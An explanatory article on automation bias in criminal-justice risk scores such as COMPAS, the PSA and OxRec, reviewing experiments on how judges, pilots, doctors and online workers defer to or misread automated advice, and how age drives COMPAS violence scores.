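# Automation bias and what users assume drives an algorithmic risk score

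## What a risk score is and what automation bias means

A risk score is a number or label that a formula assigns to a person to estimate the chance of a future event. In criminal justice the event is usually recidivism, or reoffending, which researchers measure as a new arrest or conviction within a set time. Judges see these scores when they set bail or pass sentence, and probation officers use them to write advice and plan supervision. A person still makes the decision, but may rely on the score instead of looking at the rest of the evidence, which is called automation bias. The decision maker may also misunderstand the score, for instance by thinking it measures the seriousness of the crime when it mostly reflects age. The two problems can combine, because it is hard to check a score without knowing what produced it.

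### From answers to a label

Most tools follow the same steps. An assessor answers a fixed set of questions about the person, from files, an interview or both. Each fact that enters the formula is an input, and each input has a weight, which sets how much it raises or lowers the score. The formula combines the weighted inputs into a total. The likelihood given for that total is the rate among people with the same score in the group on which the developers built or tested the tool, and it may not hold in another county. Desmarais and Lowder (2019), in *Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools*, a primer for judges and lawyers, give the example of a score that means a 20 percent likelihood of missing court. Finally, someone divides the scale into bands labeled low, moderate and high, a step Desmarais and Lowder call "a policy decision, not a scientific one".

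Three real tools recur in the research. One is COMPAS, a commercial product of Northpointe (now Equivant) that scores people from 1 to 10. Northpointe's *Measurement and Treatment Implications of COMPAS Core Scales* (2009) sets the bands for one of its scales at 1–4 for low, 5–7 for medium and 8–10 for high. The scores are deciles, which rank a person against a comparison group, so an 8 does not mean an 80 percent probability. In Michigan, a probation agent completes the assessment around the presentence interview, according to the Department of Corrections' *Administration and Use of COMPAS in the Presentence Investigation Report* (2017), which also warns that not every question counts towards risk. The judge may see much less than the agent. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, the 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed COMPAS at sentencing within limits, the risk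 portion of the report was a chart with three bars. An expert witness testified that the sentencing court did not know which state's population the tool had compared the defendant with.

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which American courts use at bail hearings, is far more open. It uses nine factors based on age, the current charge and criminal history. It produces two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest, plus a yes-or-no flag for a new violent arrest. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) lists every point value. Under the organization's *PSA Requirements* (2022), each report must show the person's result on all nine factors beside the scores. A local policy then matches the scores to conditions of release.

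Researchers at the University of Oxford built OxRec from the records of 37,100 Swedish prisoners. The Dutch version turns 13 inputs into a percentage chance of reoffending within one or two years. Probation staff ran it about 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024, according to *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, an investigation by the Dutch justice inspectorate (Inspectie JenV). Staff saw the percentage and the risk label but not the weights given to the inputs. The software copied the percentage and label into the report that reached the court. After the inspectorate found faults in the software, the Dutch justice ministry (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid) wrote in February 2026 that it aimed to bring OxRec back into use once it was repaired.

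OxRec's risk labels depend on the cutoffs chosen for each type of reoffending. For reoffending of any kind, a chance below 30 percent is "low", but for violent reoffending the chance must be below 10 percent. A 25 percent chance is therefore labelled low for reoffending of any kind and medium for violent reoffending.

Its weights are harder to interpret than points. For violent reoffending, being a woman lowers the sum by 1.364 and drug misuse raises it by 0.4117. The developers used Cox regression, which models how quickly events happen, so applying the exponential function to a weight turns it into a multiplier. Drug misuse multiplies the rate of violent reoffending by about 1.5, and being a woman cuts it to about a quarter. A probation officer could not have worked out these effects from a screen showing "7%, low".

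### An invented tool

A small made-up tool makes the difficulty easier to see. It has three inputs, and 4 points or more is "high risk".

| Input | Points | 19-year-old with a job and no record | Unemployed 45-year-old with two prior convictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age under 25 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Two or more prior convictions | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Unemployed | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | | 4 (high) | 4 (high) |

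Both people get the same score and label for entirely different reasons. The 19-year-old will stay "high" until he turns 25, whatever he does. The 45-year-old will drop below the cutoff for "high" as soon as he finds work, even though unemployment has the smallest weight in the tool.

Real tools can also give the same score for different reasons. On the PSA's scale for new arrests, a 20-year-old with a pending charge and no convictions gets 2 points for age and 3 for the charge. A 40-year-old with no pending charge can also get 5 points, with 1 each for a prior misdemeanour, a prior felony and a prior violent conviction, and 2 for an earlier sentence to incarceration. Both receive a score of 4 out of 6. But a PSA report also lists the nine answers behind the score, so a judge can see which factors produced it.

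Users can misunderstand such a score in three ways. First, they can be wrong about which facts enter the formula. A judge who assumes that the current charge counts will think the 19-year-old's "high" reflects his crime, but the invented tool doesn't use the charge. Second, they can be wrong about how much each fact weighs. Many people would guess that a criminal record counts for more than youth, but here it counts for less. Third, they can be wrong about what the formula leaves out. If the 45-year-old has just finished drug treatment or has threatened a witness, the score is the same, and somebody has to consider that fact separately. The Dutch version of OxRec, for example, has no input for severe mental illness such as psychosis, so it calculates everyone's risk as if they had none.

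These mistakes lead to different errors in the decision. A judge who adds something for the 19-year-old's youth on top of the label is double counting, because the formula already includes age. A judge who ignores the threat to the witness, believing that the tool must have covered it, leaves it out of the decision entirely.

A driver of a risk score is an input that accounts for much of the difference between people's scores, so which inputs are drivers depends on the group being scored as well as on the weights. In a youth court where every defendant is under 25, age adds 4 points to each score and explains none of the differences between them.

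### Automation bias and related terms

Automation bias means relying on an automated system's output, or on the absence of an alert, instead of checking other available evidence. It produces two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on a wrong output although other evidence contradicts it, as when a pilot shuts down the engine named by a faulty checklist while the gauges show that the fire is in the other one. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a pilot lets the aircraft drift off its altitude because no alert has sounded. In a bail hearing, a commission error might be acting on a "high" risk score that rests on a mistyped date of birth when the correct date is in the file. An omission error might be overlooking a threat in the police report because the violence flag reads "no".

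*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) treats an error as automation bias only if contrary evidence was within reach, meaning that a person with the right expertise could have recognised it as contradictory if they had made the effort. A pilot who follows a wrong instruction with nothing to contradict it has made a mistake but has not shown bias. An impossible workload can put the evidence out of reach, and then whoever set the workload is responsible for the error.

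This condition is hard to apply to risk scores. Unlike a pilot with gauges, a judge has no instrument that shows whether a defendant will reoffend, and a 40 percent score is not wrong merely because the defendant does not reoffend. On the day of the decision, only a false input, a calculation error, or an important fact outside the formula can contradict the score. To spot any of these, the judge needs at least a rough idea of what the formula contains.

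Jovchevski and colleagues also divide automation bias by what the user did with the contrary evidence. In weak automation bias, the user never looks at it, as when an officer reports "high" without opening the file. In strong automation bias, the user looks at it and follows the system anyway, as when an officer reads the file, notices the mistyped birth date and still reports "high". The weak form is consistent with mental economy, since relying on the output takes less effort than checking it. Jovchevski and colleagues regard the weak form as negligence and trace the strong form to overtrust, which means more trust than the system's performance warrants.

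For the weak form of automation bias, Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2017 experiment in which 120 final-year medical students prescribed drugs on a simulated system. In simple cases, wrong advice from the software raised omission errors by 33.3 percent and commission errors by 65.8 percent compared with no software. This was partly because the students looked up less of the information that would have exposed the mistake.

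The evidence for the strong form is more open to dispute. In a 2025 experiment, 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue, with and without advice from an AI system. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, they replaced their own answer with the system's. Of those switches, 29 improved the estimate and 38 made a correct one wrong. One objection is that the experts were unsure of themselves, in which case deferring to a good system is sensible. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that overtrust depends on how much trust the system deserves, not on how confident the user feels. They imagine a loan officer who knows that a scoring system had little data on gig workers but still defers to it about one. That officer does seem biased, but he had a specific reason to distrust the system in this case. The pathologists are not known to have had such a reason, and they could not tell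 in advance which switches would help. Their results show that experts gave up correct answers, but it is less clear that they were unreasonable to do so.

The same paper cites a 2024 experiment that is better evidence. Participants in a trust game first judged how likely a partner was to cooperate. Among those who judged the partner very likely to refuse, 6 percent cooperated when they received no advice, and 44 percent cooperated when advice labelled as coming from an AI encouraged them to. Advice labelled as coming from an expert had no significant effect.

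Automation bias differs from anchoring, algorithm aversion and selective adherence. Anchoring is forming an estimate too close to a number seen beforehand, and it can affect even someone who checks everything and has no particular faith in machines. Inspectie JenV saw a risk of anchoring in OxRec because the software displayed its result and then immediately asked the officer for a final judgement. Algorithm aversion is rejecting advice from an algorithm that one would accept from a person, often after seeing the algorithm make a mistake. Selective adherence is following a score more readily when it fits what one already believes, so the same officer can seem to defer to the score in one case and dismiss it in the next.

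An override is a recorded decision that departs from the score or its recommendation. Some tools let the assessor raise or lower the risk level before the judge sees it, which Desmarais and Lowder distinguish from the judge's own discretion. A "high" rating from such a tool may therefore partly reflect the assessor's opinion.

### Measuring reliance

The simplest measure of reliance is the agreement rate, the share of cases in which the decision matches the output. A high rate does not necessarily indicate deference, because two competent assessors looking at the same person should often agree. Dutch probation staff reached the same risk level as OxRec in 78 percent of cases, but Inspectie JenV says that it cannot establish whether the staff would have judged differently without the tool.

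A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, shows how large that gap can be. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) compares bail hearings in which the judge received the PSA and its recommendation with hearings in which the judge did not. The recommendation was either cash bail or a signature bond, which is release without a deposit. The judge's decisions matched the recommendation in 75.5 percent of cases when the judge saw it and 69.9 percent when the judge did not. Seeing the recommendation therefore raised agreement by about 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0. Much of the remaining agreement would be expected by chance, because both the judge and the tool favoured signature bonds in most cases. At those rates, they would have agreed about 57 percent of the time even if their choices had been unrelated.

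The tool caused the 5.6-point change, but the change does not measure automation bias, because a judge who moves towards good advice is using it properly. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant improvement in the judge's decisions, but this alone does not show that the judge neglected other evidence. People may also defer to a score they do not much trust in order to protect themselves. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom doubted that risk tools were reliable but preferred to use them because doing so lowered their own professional risk.

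Switching after advice is a more precise measure. Researchers record a person's judgement before and after the advice and count the changes. The pathologists switched in 12 percent of their assisted estimates. Researchers can require that first judgement in an experiment, but court files usually lack it. The count also includes both good and bad changes.

The measure closest to automation bias is how often people follow wrong advice. The 38 spoiled estimates are 7 percent of all 560, but that total includes cases in which the system was right, so the percentage does not show how often the experts resisted a wrong answer. This is harder to measure with reoffending, because someone has to know that the score was wrong. Researchers can plant a false score in an experiment, or look for a tool that miscalculated in real use and ask whether anyone noticed.

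### Three views of the problem

People who study or criticise these tools disagree about which failing matters most. Some think users defer too much, treating the score as the answer and no longer looking for reasons to doubt it. Others think users misunderstand what goes into the score, so even a careful, independent-minded judge can misuse it. Still others think users mostly discount the score, or follow it only when it matches their own judgment.

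## The view that people defer too much to the score

The law usually has a person review the score so that somebody can catch its mistakes. Those who think users defer too much doubt that this works. If a judge accepts a wrong score almost as readily as a right one, the review adds little protection. It may even do harm, because everyone else assumes that somebody is checking the score.

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) applies this view to policy. Green examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals on how people should oversee government algorithms, and concluded from the research that people cannot reliably do what these documents ask of them. He argues that such policies let an agency defend a faulty tool by pointing out that an official has the last word, and blame that official when the tool goes wrong. He would instead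 require agencies to justify each tool in writing, with evidence that the oversight works, and win public approval before using it. His argument relies on experiments, the earliest of which did not involve courts.

### Flight simulators

In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment in which 80 students flew a simple simulated aircraft. Skitka describes the task in *Automation*, her final report to NASA on the research. Each student used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while watching a set of gauges and a map. Whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a waypoint, the student had to press the right button. There were 100 of these events over eight trials. Half the students also had an automated aid that announced each event and displayed which button to press.

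The experimenters had programmed the aid to give no alert for six events and a wrong instruction at six others. They warned the students that the aid was not completely reliable, and told them that the gauges and map were always right. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, or 41 percent. Students without it missed 0.18 of the same six, or 3 percent. Students with the aid followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, or 65 percent. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one followed none.

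The 65 percent has no comparison group, because people without the aid had no instructions from it to follow. But the students followed most of the aid's wrong instructions even though the correct reading was on the same screen and they expected the aid to make mistakes. On average, they guessed that its instructions were right 82 percent of the time, when the true figure was 94 percent.

Professional pilots made the same kind of mistake in a more realistic simulator. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the cockpit display showed a false engine fire message. Before the flight, the researchers had reminded the pilots of five other signs of fire they could check. Nearly all of them shut down the engine anyway. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said the message alone was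 not enough to diagnose a fire.

### Why people might defer

The simplest explanation for people deferring too much is that it saves effort. Accepting the aid's answer takes no effort, while checking it takes work that usually turns out to have been unnecessary.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, put more emphasis on attention. They reviewed research on automation bias and on complacency, which means monitoring an automated system too little, and proposed one model for both. Complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. The students in the simulator were in this position, because they had to work the joystick all the time. Fewer hearings should help judges who neglect the file because they have forty bail hearings that morning, but may not help judges who neglect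 it because the score feels like enough.

People may also treat a computer as an authority. Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021), in *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, tested this with about 1,500 participants in three experiments. Participants guessed how many people were in a photograph, received advice, and guessed again. The advice came with one of two labels, either an algorithm trained on 5,000 images or the average guess of 5,000 people. The researchers measured how far each person moved:

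weight on advice = (second guess − first guess) ÷ (advice − first guess)

Someone who first guesses 100, reads the advice "200" and changes to 140 gives the advice a weight of 0.4. In the first experiment, everyone received the true number as advice, but labelling it as an algorithm's raised the weight by about 0.11, and by a little more on difficult photographs. The third experiment also included advice that was twice the true number. Participants gave this advice less weight, and the drop was larger for the algorithm (more than 0.14) than for the crowd (0.11). So the label makes people rely more on advice, but part of that effect disappears when the advice looks wrong. People can see such an error by looking at the photograph, but a risk score of 8 that should have been a 5 does not look wrong in the same way.

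The last explanation is shared responsibility. People put less effort into a task when others share it, and the researchers suggested, according to Aviation Today, that the same happens when the teammate is a computer. In Skitka's data, students who felt that the aid let them offload responsibility made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (0.66). The students answered the questions about responsibility after flying, though, so some may have been explaining mistakes they had already made.

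A second experiment in the same report is more informative because it varied the crew size. Skitka assigned 144 students to fly alone or in pairs, with both members of a pair responsible for monitoring. Pairs did no better than students flying alone. Across all groups, students missed an average of 1.85 of six unannounced events (omission errors) and followed 3.25 of six wrong instructions (commission errors). Neither telling students that they must verify every instruction nor displaying the word "Verify" beside each one made a significant difference. Explaining the two kinds of error beforehand reduced commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 but had no effect on omissions. These results are discouraging for courts, where a probation officer may expect the judge to question a risk score and the judge may assume that the officer already has.

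### The score as an anchor

Vaccaro and Waldo tested this with COMPAS in two experiments published in 2019. In the first, they showed 225 online workers profiles of the same 40 defendants, drawn from real arrests in Broward County, Florida. Each profile listed the defendant's race, sex, age, charge and criminal record. The workers rated each defendant's risk and predicted whether he or she would commit another crime within two years. They earned a dollar, plus two more if over 65 percent of their predictions were right.

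One group of 75 saw only the profiles and predicted correctly 54.2 percent of the time. A second group also saw the COMPAS score and was right 51.0 percent of the time. A third saw the score with a disclaimer, modelled on the Wisconsin Supreme Court's wording in *Loomis*, that some studies had questioned whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as higher risk. This group was right 53.5 percent of the time. Neither the score nor the disclaimer made a statistically significant difference to accuracy.

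COMPAS alone was right 65.0 percent of the time, so workers who had copied its predictions would have done much better than any of the three groups. Taken alone, this result counts against the view that people defer too much. When asked how they had used the score, some workers said they ignored it, some said they relied on it heavily, and others said they started from it or used it to confirm what they already thought.

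The second experiment used the same defendants as the first but changed their COMPAS scores. One group of workers saw each score lowered by 3 points, to a minimum of 0, and the other saw it raised by 3, to a maximum of 10. The workers' own ratings averaged 3.88 in the low group and 5.96 in the high group. Since both groups rated the same defendants, the displayed scores produced the difference.

Vaccaro and Waldo summarise this with an anchoring index, which divides the difference between the two groups' answers by the difference between the scores they saw. The index is 0 percent if workers ignore the score and 100 percent if they copy it. Suppose the defendant shown as a 2 to one group and an 8 to the other received average ratings of 4 and 6. The ratings differ by 2 and the displayed scores by 6, so the index is 33 percent. For a defendant whose real score was 9, the groups saw 6 and 10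 because scores were capped at 10, so the same 2-point difference in ratings gives an index of 50 percent.

Vaccaro and Waldo report an average index of 56.7 percent across the 40 defendants, which seems high given their other averages. The ratings differed by 2.08 points on average, and the displayed scores never differed by more than 6, so the index must be at least 35 percent. An index of 57 percent would require the displayed scores to differ by less than 4 points on average, but they differed by 5 or 6 for most possible COMPAS scores. Still, even 35 percent is a large effect for a number that the experimenters had falsified.

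One reason false scores moved ratings so much, when real scores had left accuracy unchanged, is that ordinary people and COMPAS tend to make similar predictions. A real score is therefore often close to what people already thought, while a false score pulls them away from their own view, which makes its influence visible. The two experiments also measured different things. The first counted right and wrong yes-or-no predictions, while the second averaged ratings on a scale, and a rating can move a long way without changing a yes to a no.

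In *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions*, Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021) asked 531 online workers to estimate the chance that offenders sentenced in Pennsylvania would be rearrested within three years, and then to predict, yes or no, whether they would be. One group saw a risk assessment tool's percentage alongside each offender's profile. The other group answered first, then saw the percentage and could revise both answers. This second group moved their estimates 37 percent of the way towards the tool's on average, but changed only 10.2 percent of their yes-or-no answers.

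The experiment mainly tested whether the order mattered. If people anchor on a number they see first, workers who saw the tool's percentage from the start should have ended up closer to it than workers who answered first and then revised. Instead, they ended up farther from it, an average of 16.1 percentage points away compared with 13.3 for those who revised. Before seeing the percentage, the workers who answered first had been 18.8 points away. In both groups, the yes-or-no answers disagreed with the tool 34.6 percent of the time.

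Fogliato and colleagues conclude that their participants did not anchor, but this contradicts Vaccaro and Waldo less directly than it seems to. Vaccaro and Waldo asked whether the tool's number moves people at all, while Fogliato and colleagues asked whether it moves them more when they see it first. Their participants moved towards the tool in both groups, by 5.5 points if they answered before seeing the number and by about 2.7 if they saw it first, with the former group's unaided answers as the starting point for both.

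The same tool can appear twice as influential when an experiment asks for an answer both before and after the advice, rather than only after it. Perhaps being asked again makes people think they ought to revise. Fogliato and colleagues suggest another explanation, that committing to a first answer may have made people more aware of the tool's influence. Either way, a judge who opens a report with the score already in it resembles the workers who saw the percentage from the start, so experiments that record a first answer may overstate the effect in court.

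There are other reasons to be cautious about applying the Pennsylvania study's results to court. Its workers spent a median of ten seconds on each assessment, and their answers did not affect anyone's liberty. They also only had to make predictions, while judges have to choose a sentence, and risk is only one factor in that choice. Among drug offenders in the same Pennsylvania data, judges incarcerated 68 percent of those charged with felonies and 21 percent of those charged with misdemeanours, although the two groups' rearrest rates were almost the same. A score that changes a judge's estimate of risk may therefore have a much smaller effect on the sentence.

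But anchors can influence judges. In a 2006 experiment by Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, judges rolled a pair of loaded dice before proposing a sentence for a shoplifter. They proposed an average of five months after a low roll and eight months after a high one.

### Doctors with faulty advice

Medicine allows a stronger test, because doctors are experts in the task and researchers usually know the right answer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced,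 the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent. Readers had a suggestion in both cases, so the drop combines the harm of wrong advice with the loss of good advice. Still, it seems very unlikely that trained readers working alone would have rated four out of five of those mammograms incorrectly.

Chatbots give advice in fluent prose instead of a category. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Reviewers scored the diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each doctor was in. Doctors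 given sound recommendations averaged 84.9 percent, and those given some faulty ones averaged 73.3 percent. The adjusted difference was 14.0 points. About 70 percent of participants in both groups chose to consult the chatbot, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

That average includes three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the loss on the three faulty cases was about twice the average. Because the researchers planted the errors, the result does not depend on how good the chatbot was. A weakness of the study is that the comparison group received good advice instead of none, so some of the doctors who got a faulty case wrong might also have got it wrong without advice.

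*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports an experiment with 223 health professionals that addresses that problem. Correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions, while incorrect advice lowered their accuracy significantly below the baseline of no advice. That drop is better evidence of deference.

The closest medical parallel to a recidivism score is a 2026 simulation, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*. Trainee radiologists assessed breast images alongside a language model's estimate of cancer risk. The researchers deliberately made the estimate wrong in half of the 300 assessments, for instance by showing an intermediate risk for a benign finding. The trainees chose the right next step in 84.0 percent of assessments with a correct estimate and 67.3 percent with a wrong one. Diagnostic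 accuracy fell among early-stage trainees but held steady among advanced ones. This is encouraging about expertise, but radiologists can learn from biopsies which readings were wrong, while a judge who detains someone never finds out whether that person would have reoffended.

In June 2026, Qazi and colleagues published a follow-up, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, with 72 doctors, ChatGPT-5.1 and planted errors in three of six cases. Half of the doctors also saw the chatbot's general accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each case, based on how accurate three other language models had rated the chatbot's answer. They scored 7.6 points higher than the doctors who saw only the recommendations, although the plausible range was 1.4 to 13.9. Some of the deference seems to have come from not knowing which answers to double-check.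 But the traffic light also gave doctors new information, so the trial cannot show how much better they would have done by paying closer attention to what they already had.

Doctors do not always defer. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports a trial in which 6.5 percent of the model's responses contained clinically significant fabrications, and the supervising cardiologists caught most of them. Doctors can also benefit too little from a good model. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) cites an earlier randomised study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although the model performed well alone. The workers in Vaccaro and Waldo's first experiment similarly benefited too little from COMPAS.

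### When following the tool is reasonable

People can accept many wrong scores without being careless. If COMPAS is right 65 percent of the time and a person working alone is right 54 percent of the time, that person does best to follow COMPAS unless there is a particular reason not to, even though many of the scores will be wrong. The same reasoning applies to people who accepted the falsified scores in the second COMPAS experiment. Workers who moved halfway towards a better predictor were arguably trusting it too little.

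Even the flight simulator results partly support this objection. On the 88 events where the aid worked properly, students who had it averaged 83 correct responses, against 72 for those without it. Students with the aid did much worse on the other 12 events, but they still averaged more correct responses over all 100, 89 against 84. If students wanted the highest total and could only trust the aid throughout or work without it, they were right to trust it.

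The students could also have checked instructions against the gauges, though, which they knew were always right and could see by glancing at another part of the screen. That would have kept most of the benefit and avoided most of the commission errors. The pilots who shut down a healthy engine also had other indicators to check, and by their own account knew that they should. These studies meet the objection's standard, because people followed the output when they had grounds to know better. The study of judges and dice meets it too, since nobody thinks that dice contain information about a shoplifter.

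The medical trials come close to showing that people defer too much. The doctors could weigh the facts of each case against the faulty recommendation, and those in Qazi's trials had training in evaluating a chatbot's output. But a difficult case can support more than one diagnosis, so an unsure doctor, like the pathologists who switched their answers, may have had good reason to defer.

The COMPAS experiments are weakest on whether people defer too much. A worker who saw an 8 instead of a 5 had only a few lines of profile to compare it with, and couldn't tell that anyone had altered the score. The experiments show that a wrong score influences a worker's own rating, but not that the worker was unreasonable to rely on it.

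This may be enough for Green's argument. A rule that relies on judges to catch bad scores fails if they cannot catch them, and it makes no difference to the defendant whether the judge was careless or lacked the information to assess the score. But the remedy depends on the cause, since a careless judge needs a reason to open the file and an uninformed one needs to know what goes into the score.

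## The view that people misread a score because they do not know what drives it

Stevenson and Slobogin (2018) make the fullest argument that a careful judge can still misread a risk score. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments and the Double-Edged Sword of Youth*, they argue that youth alone can push a defendant into "high risk", and that judges may not realise this and may then punish him for being young.

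### Youth raises risk and lowers blame

When sentencing, judges usually consider how likely a person is to offend again and how much they are to blame for this offence. Young people are more impulsive and more easily led by friends, which makes them more likely to reoffend but less to blame. The US Supreme Court relied on their lesser blame when it barred the death penalty for offenders under 18 in 2005 and mandatory life sentences without parole for them in 2012. Some states extend leniency to offenders as old as 21 or 25.

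Stevenson and Slobogin accept that a judge might legitimately increase a sentence because youth raises risk and reduce it because youth lessens blame, though they consider the law on this unsettled. They object to treating youth as a reason for more blame. They compare this to *Huckaby v. Florida*, a 1977 case in which the trial judge accepted that mental illness made the defendant less culpable, then sentenced him to death partly because the murder was gruesome. The Florida Supreme Court reversed the sentence because, as far as the record showed, the illness had made the murder gruesome.

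They think a risk label can lead to the same mistake. "High risk of violence" describes a probability, but it sounds like a description of a bad person. Courts often mention dangerousness and character together, and many legal scholars tie character to blame. A judge who doesn't know that the label resulted from the defendant's youth may therefore count youth against the defendant twice, once as risk and once as bad character.

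Suppose a judge starts at 24 months for an offence, takes off 6 because the defendant is 19 and so less to blame, and adds 6 because someone that age is more likely to reoffend. The sentence is still 24 months. If the words "high risk" also make him seem a worse person and the judge adds another 6 months for that, he gets 30 months, and the extra time comes entirely from his age. The judge has used the unadjusted score to assess blame, which it does not measure. This differs from double counting in the earlier sense, where a judge adjusts the score for a fact already in the formula.

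Stevenson and Slobogin illustrate the problem with two imaginary defendants. James, 18, is charged with possessing marijuana, has another marijuana charge pending, and once missed a court date. Carl, 40, is charged with aggravated assault, has convictions for armed robbery and selling cocaine, and has spent two years in prison. Stevenson and Slobogin think it "very possible" that COMPAS would give both men the same score for violence. James's score would then be mostly due to his age, while Carl's would be mostly due to things he chose to do.

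### Reconstructing the violence score

The argument needs evidence that age has this much influence. Northpointe had named the components of the COMPAS violence score but not their weights, so Stevenson and Slobogin tried to infer them from its results. They used 4,020 pretrial cases from Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, which the news organisation ProPublica had obtained through a public records request. They tested how well seven factors predicted each person's COMPAS score, rather than whether the person would reoffend: age, current charge, juvenile record, number of prior arrests, prior imprisonment, gender and race.

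Their measure is the share of variation that a factor explains. Imagine having to guess each defendant's score while knowing nothing about him. The best guess is the average, and the misses will often be large. Now imagine learning everyone's age and guessing the average score for people of that age. The guesses get better, and the share explained is the proportion by which the squared misses shrink:

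share explained = 1 − (squared misses knowing the factor ÷ squared misses knowing nothing)

Stevenson and Slobogin used adjusted R², a version of this measure that corrects for the number of variables, because a model with enough variables will fit some of the data by chance.

| Facts used to predict the violence score | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Age | 57% |
| Criminal history (current charge, juvenile record, prior arrests, prior imprisonment) | About 20% |
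| Gender and race | 10% |
| Age and number of prior arrests | 68% |
| All seven factors | 72% |

The 57 percent is what they call age's individual explanatory power, meaning how well age predicts the score on its own. That figure also includes effects of other factors correlated with age. If older defendants have longer records, for instance, some of the effect of those records will show up as an effect of age.

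Marginal explanatory power accounts for this overlap by measuring how much worse the prediction gets when one factor is removed from the full set. All seven factors together explain 72 percent of the variation, and the six other than age explain 24 percent, so age adds 48 percentage points. No other factor adds more than 5. Prior arrests add 11 points when age is the only other factor, but less when added last, because the other factors already contain much of the same information.

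These percentages are based on squared errors, which makes the predictions sound more accurate than they are. The violence scores had a standard deviation of 0.86, which is roughly the typical error from always guessing the average. Knowing a person's age reduces that error to about 0.56, and knowing all seven factors reduces it to about 0.46. Age is by far the best single predictor of the score, but two people of the same age can still have quite different scores.

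The paper also reports that 18-year-olds had violence scores twice as high, on average, as 40-year-olds. That ratio means little because the raw scores are negative, and Stevenson and Slobogin added five to each to make them positive. If they had added ten, the same gap would have produced a much smaller ratio. The percentages in the table don't have this problem, because adding the same number to everyone's score doesn't change how much the scores vary.

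Age matters much less in COMPAS's other main score, which covers reoffending of any kind. Age alone explains 27 percent of the variation in that score and adds 23 percentage points to what the other factors explain. A judge told that "COMPAS is mostly age" would therefore have a roughly accurate description of only one of the two scores.

### From the group to one defendant

A share of variation describes differences across a group, so it does not explain why one defendant scored high. It would be wrong to tell Carl's judge that 57 percent of his score comes from age. Carl is older than the average defendant in the data, who was about 36, so his age probably lowered his score. Stevenson and Slobogin recognise this in their example, where James and Carl get the same label for different reasons, but a reader who remembers only the 57 percent figure could easily misapply it.

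The figure also depends on the group studied, which was people facing pretrial decisions in one county. Only 7 percent of them had previously been in a Florida prison, and where most people have short records, differences in record cannot explain much of the score. The argument is mainly about sentencing. Convicted felons probably have longer and more varied records, so criminal history might well explain more of their scores.

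Some of the score's inputs were missing from the data, too. The violence score uses a scale of past violence, but the data had only a total count of prior arrests, so a man with five arrests for shoplifting looked the same as a man with five for assault. The 20 percent may therefore understate how much the score depends on criminal history. The data also lacked employment, which the score takes into account. If unemployment raises scores and young defendants are more often unemployed, some of age's apparent effect is due to unemployment.

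Stevenson and Slobogin reply that this makes little practical difference, since young people get much higher scores either way. That is a fair reply about how COMPAS treats young defendants as a group. It is less convincing for a judge deciding how far to discount one young man's score, because the young man may have a steady job, and then the part that really came from unemployment would not apply to him.

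The paper shows that age strongly predicts the violence score, but its largest gap is that it has no data on whether judges know this, or whether "high risk" makes them think worse of a defendant's character. For the claim about character, Stevenson and Slobogin rely on legal opinions, including a Supreme Court case about how jurors react to seeing a defendant in shackles. A judge reading a chart in a report may not react the same way.

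The judge also knows how old the defendant is and may guess that youth raised the score. *Young and Dangerous*, a comment in the *Michigan Law Review* that builds on their argument, notes that judges usually receive only the risk category and not the calculation behind it. Judges therefore probably don't know what drives the score, but we can't infer from this which way they err. The comment also cites evidence that Virginia judges treated young offenders less harshly than their scores recommended.

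### Age in other tools

Risk tools commonly rely on age, as COMPAS does. For several tools with public formulas, Stevenson and Slobogin compared the points for being 18 instead of 50 with the points for some part of a criminal record.

| Tool | Points for being 18, not 50 | Points for part of a criminal record |
|---|---|---|
| Federal tool used after conviction (PCRA) | 2 | 2 for three to six prior arrests |
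| Federal pretrial tool (PTRA) | 2 | 2 for five or more felony convictions |
| Public Safety Assessment (PSA) | 2 | 2 for three or more violent convictions |
| Static-99, for men's sexual reoffending | 2 | 1 for any violent, non-sexual conviction |
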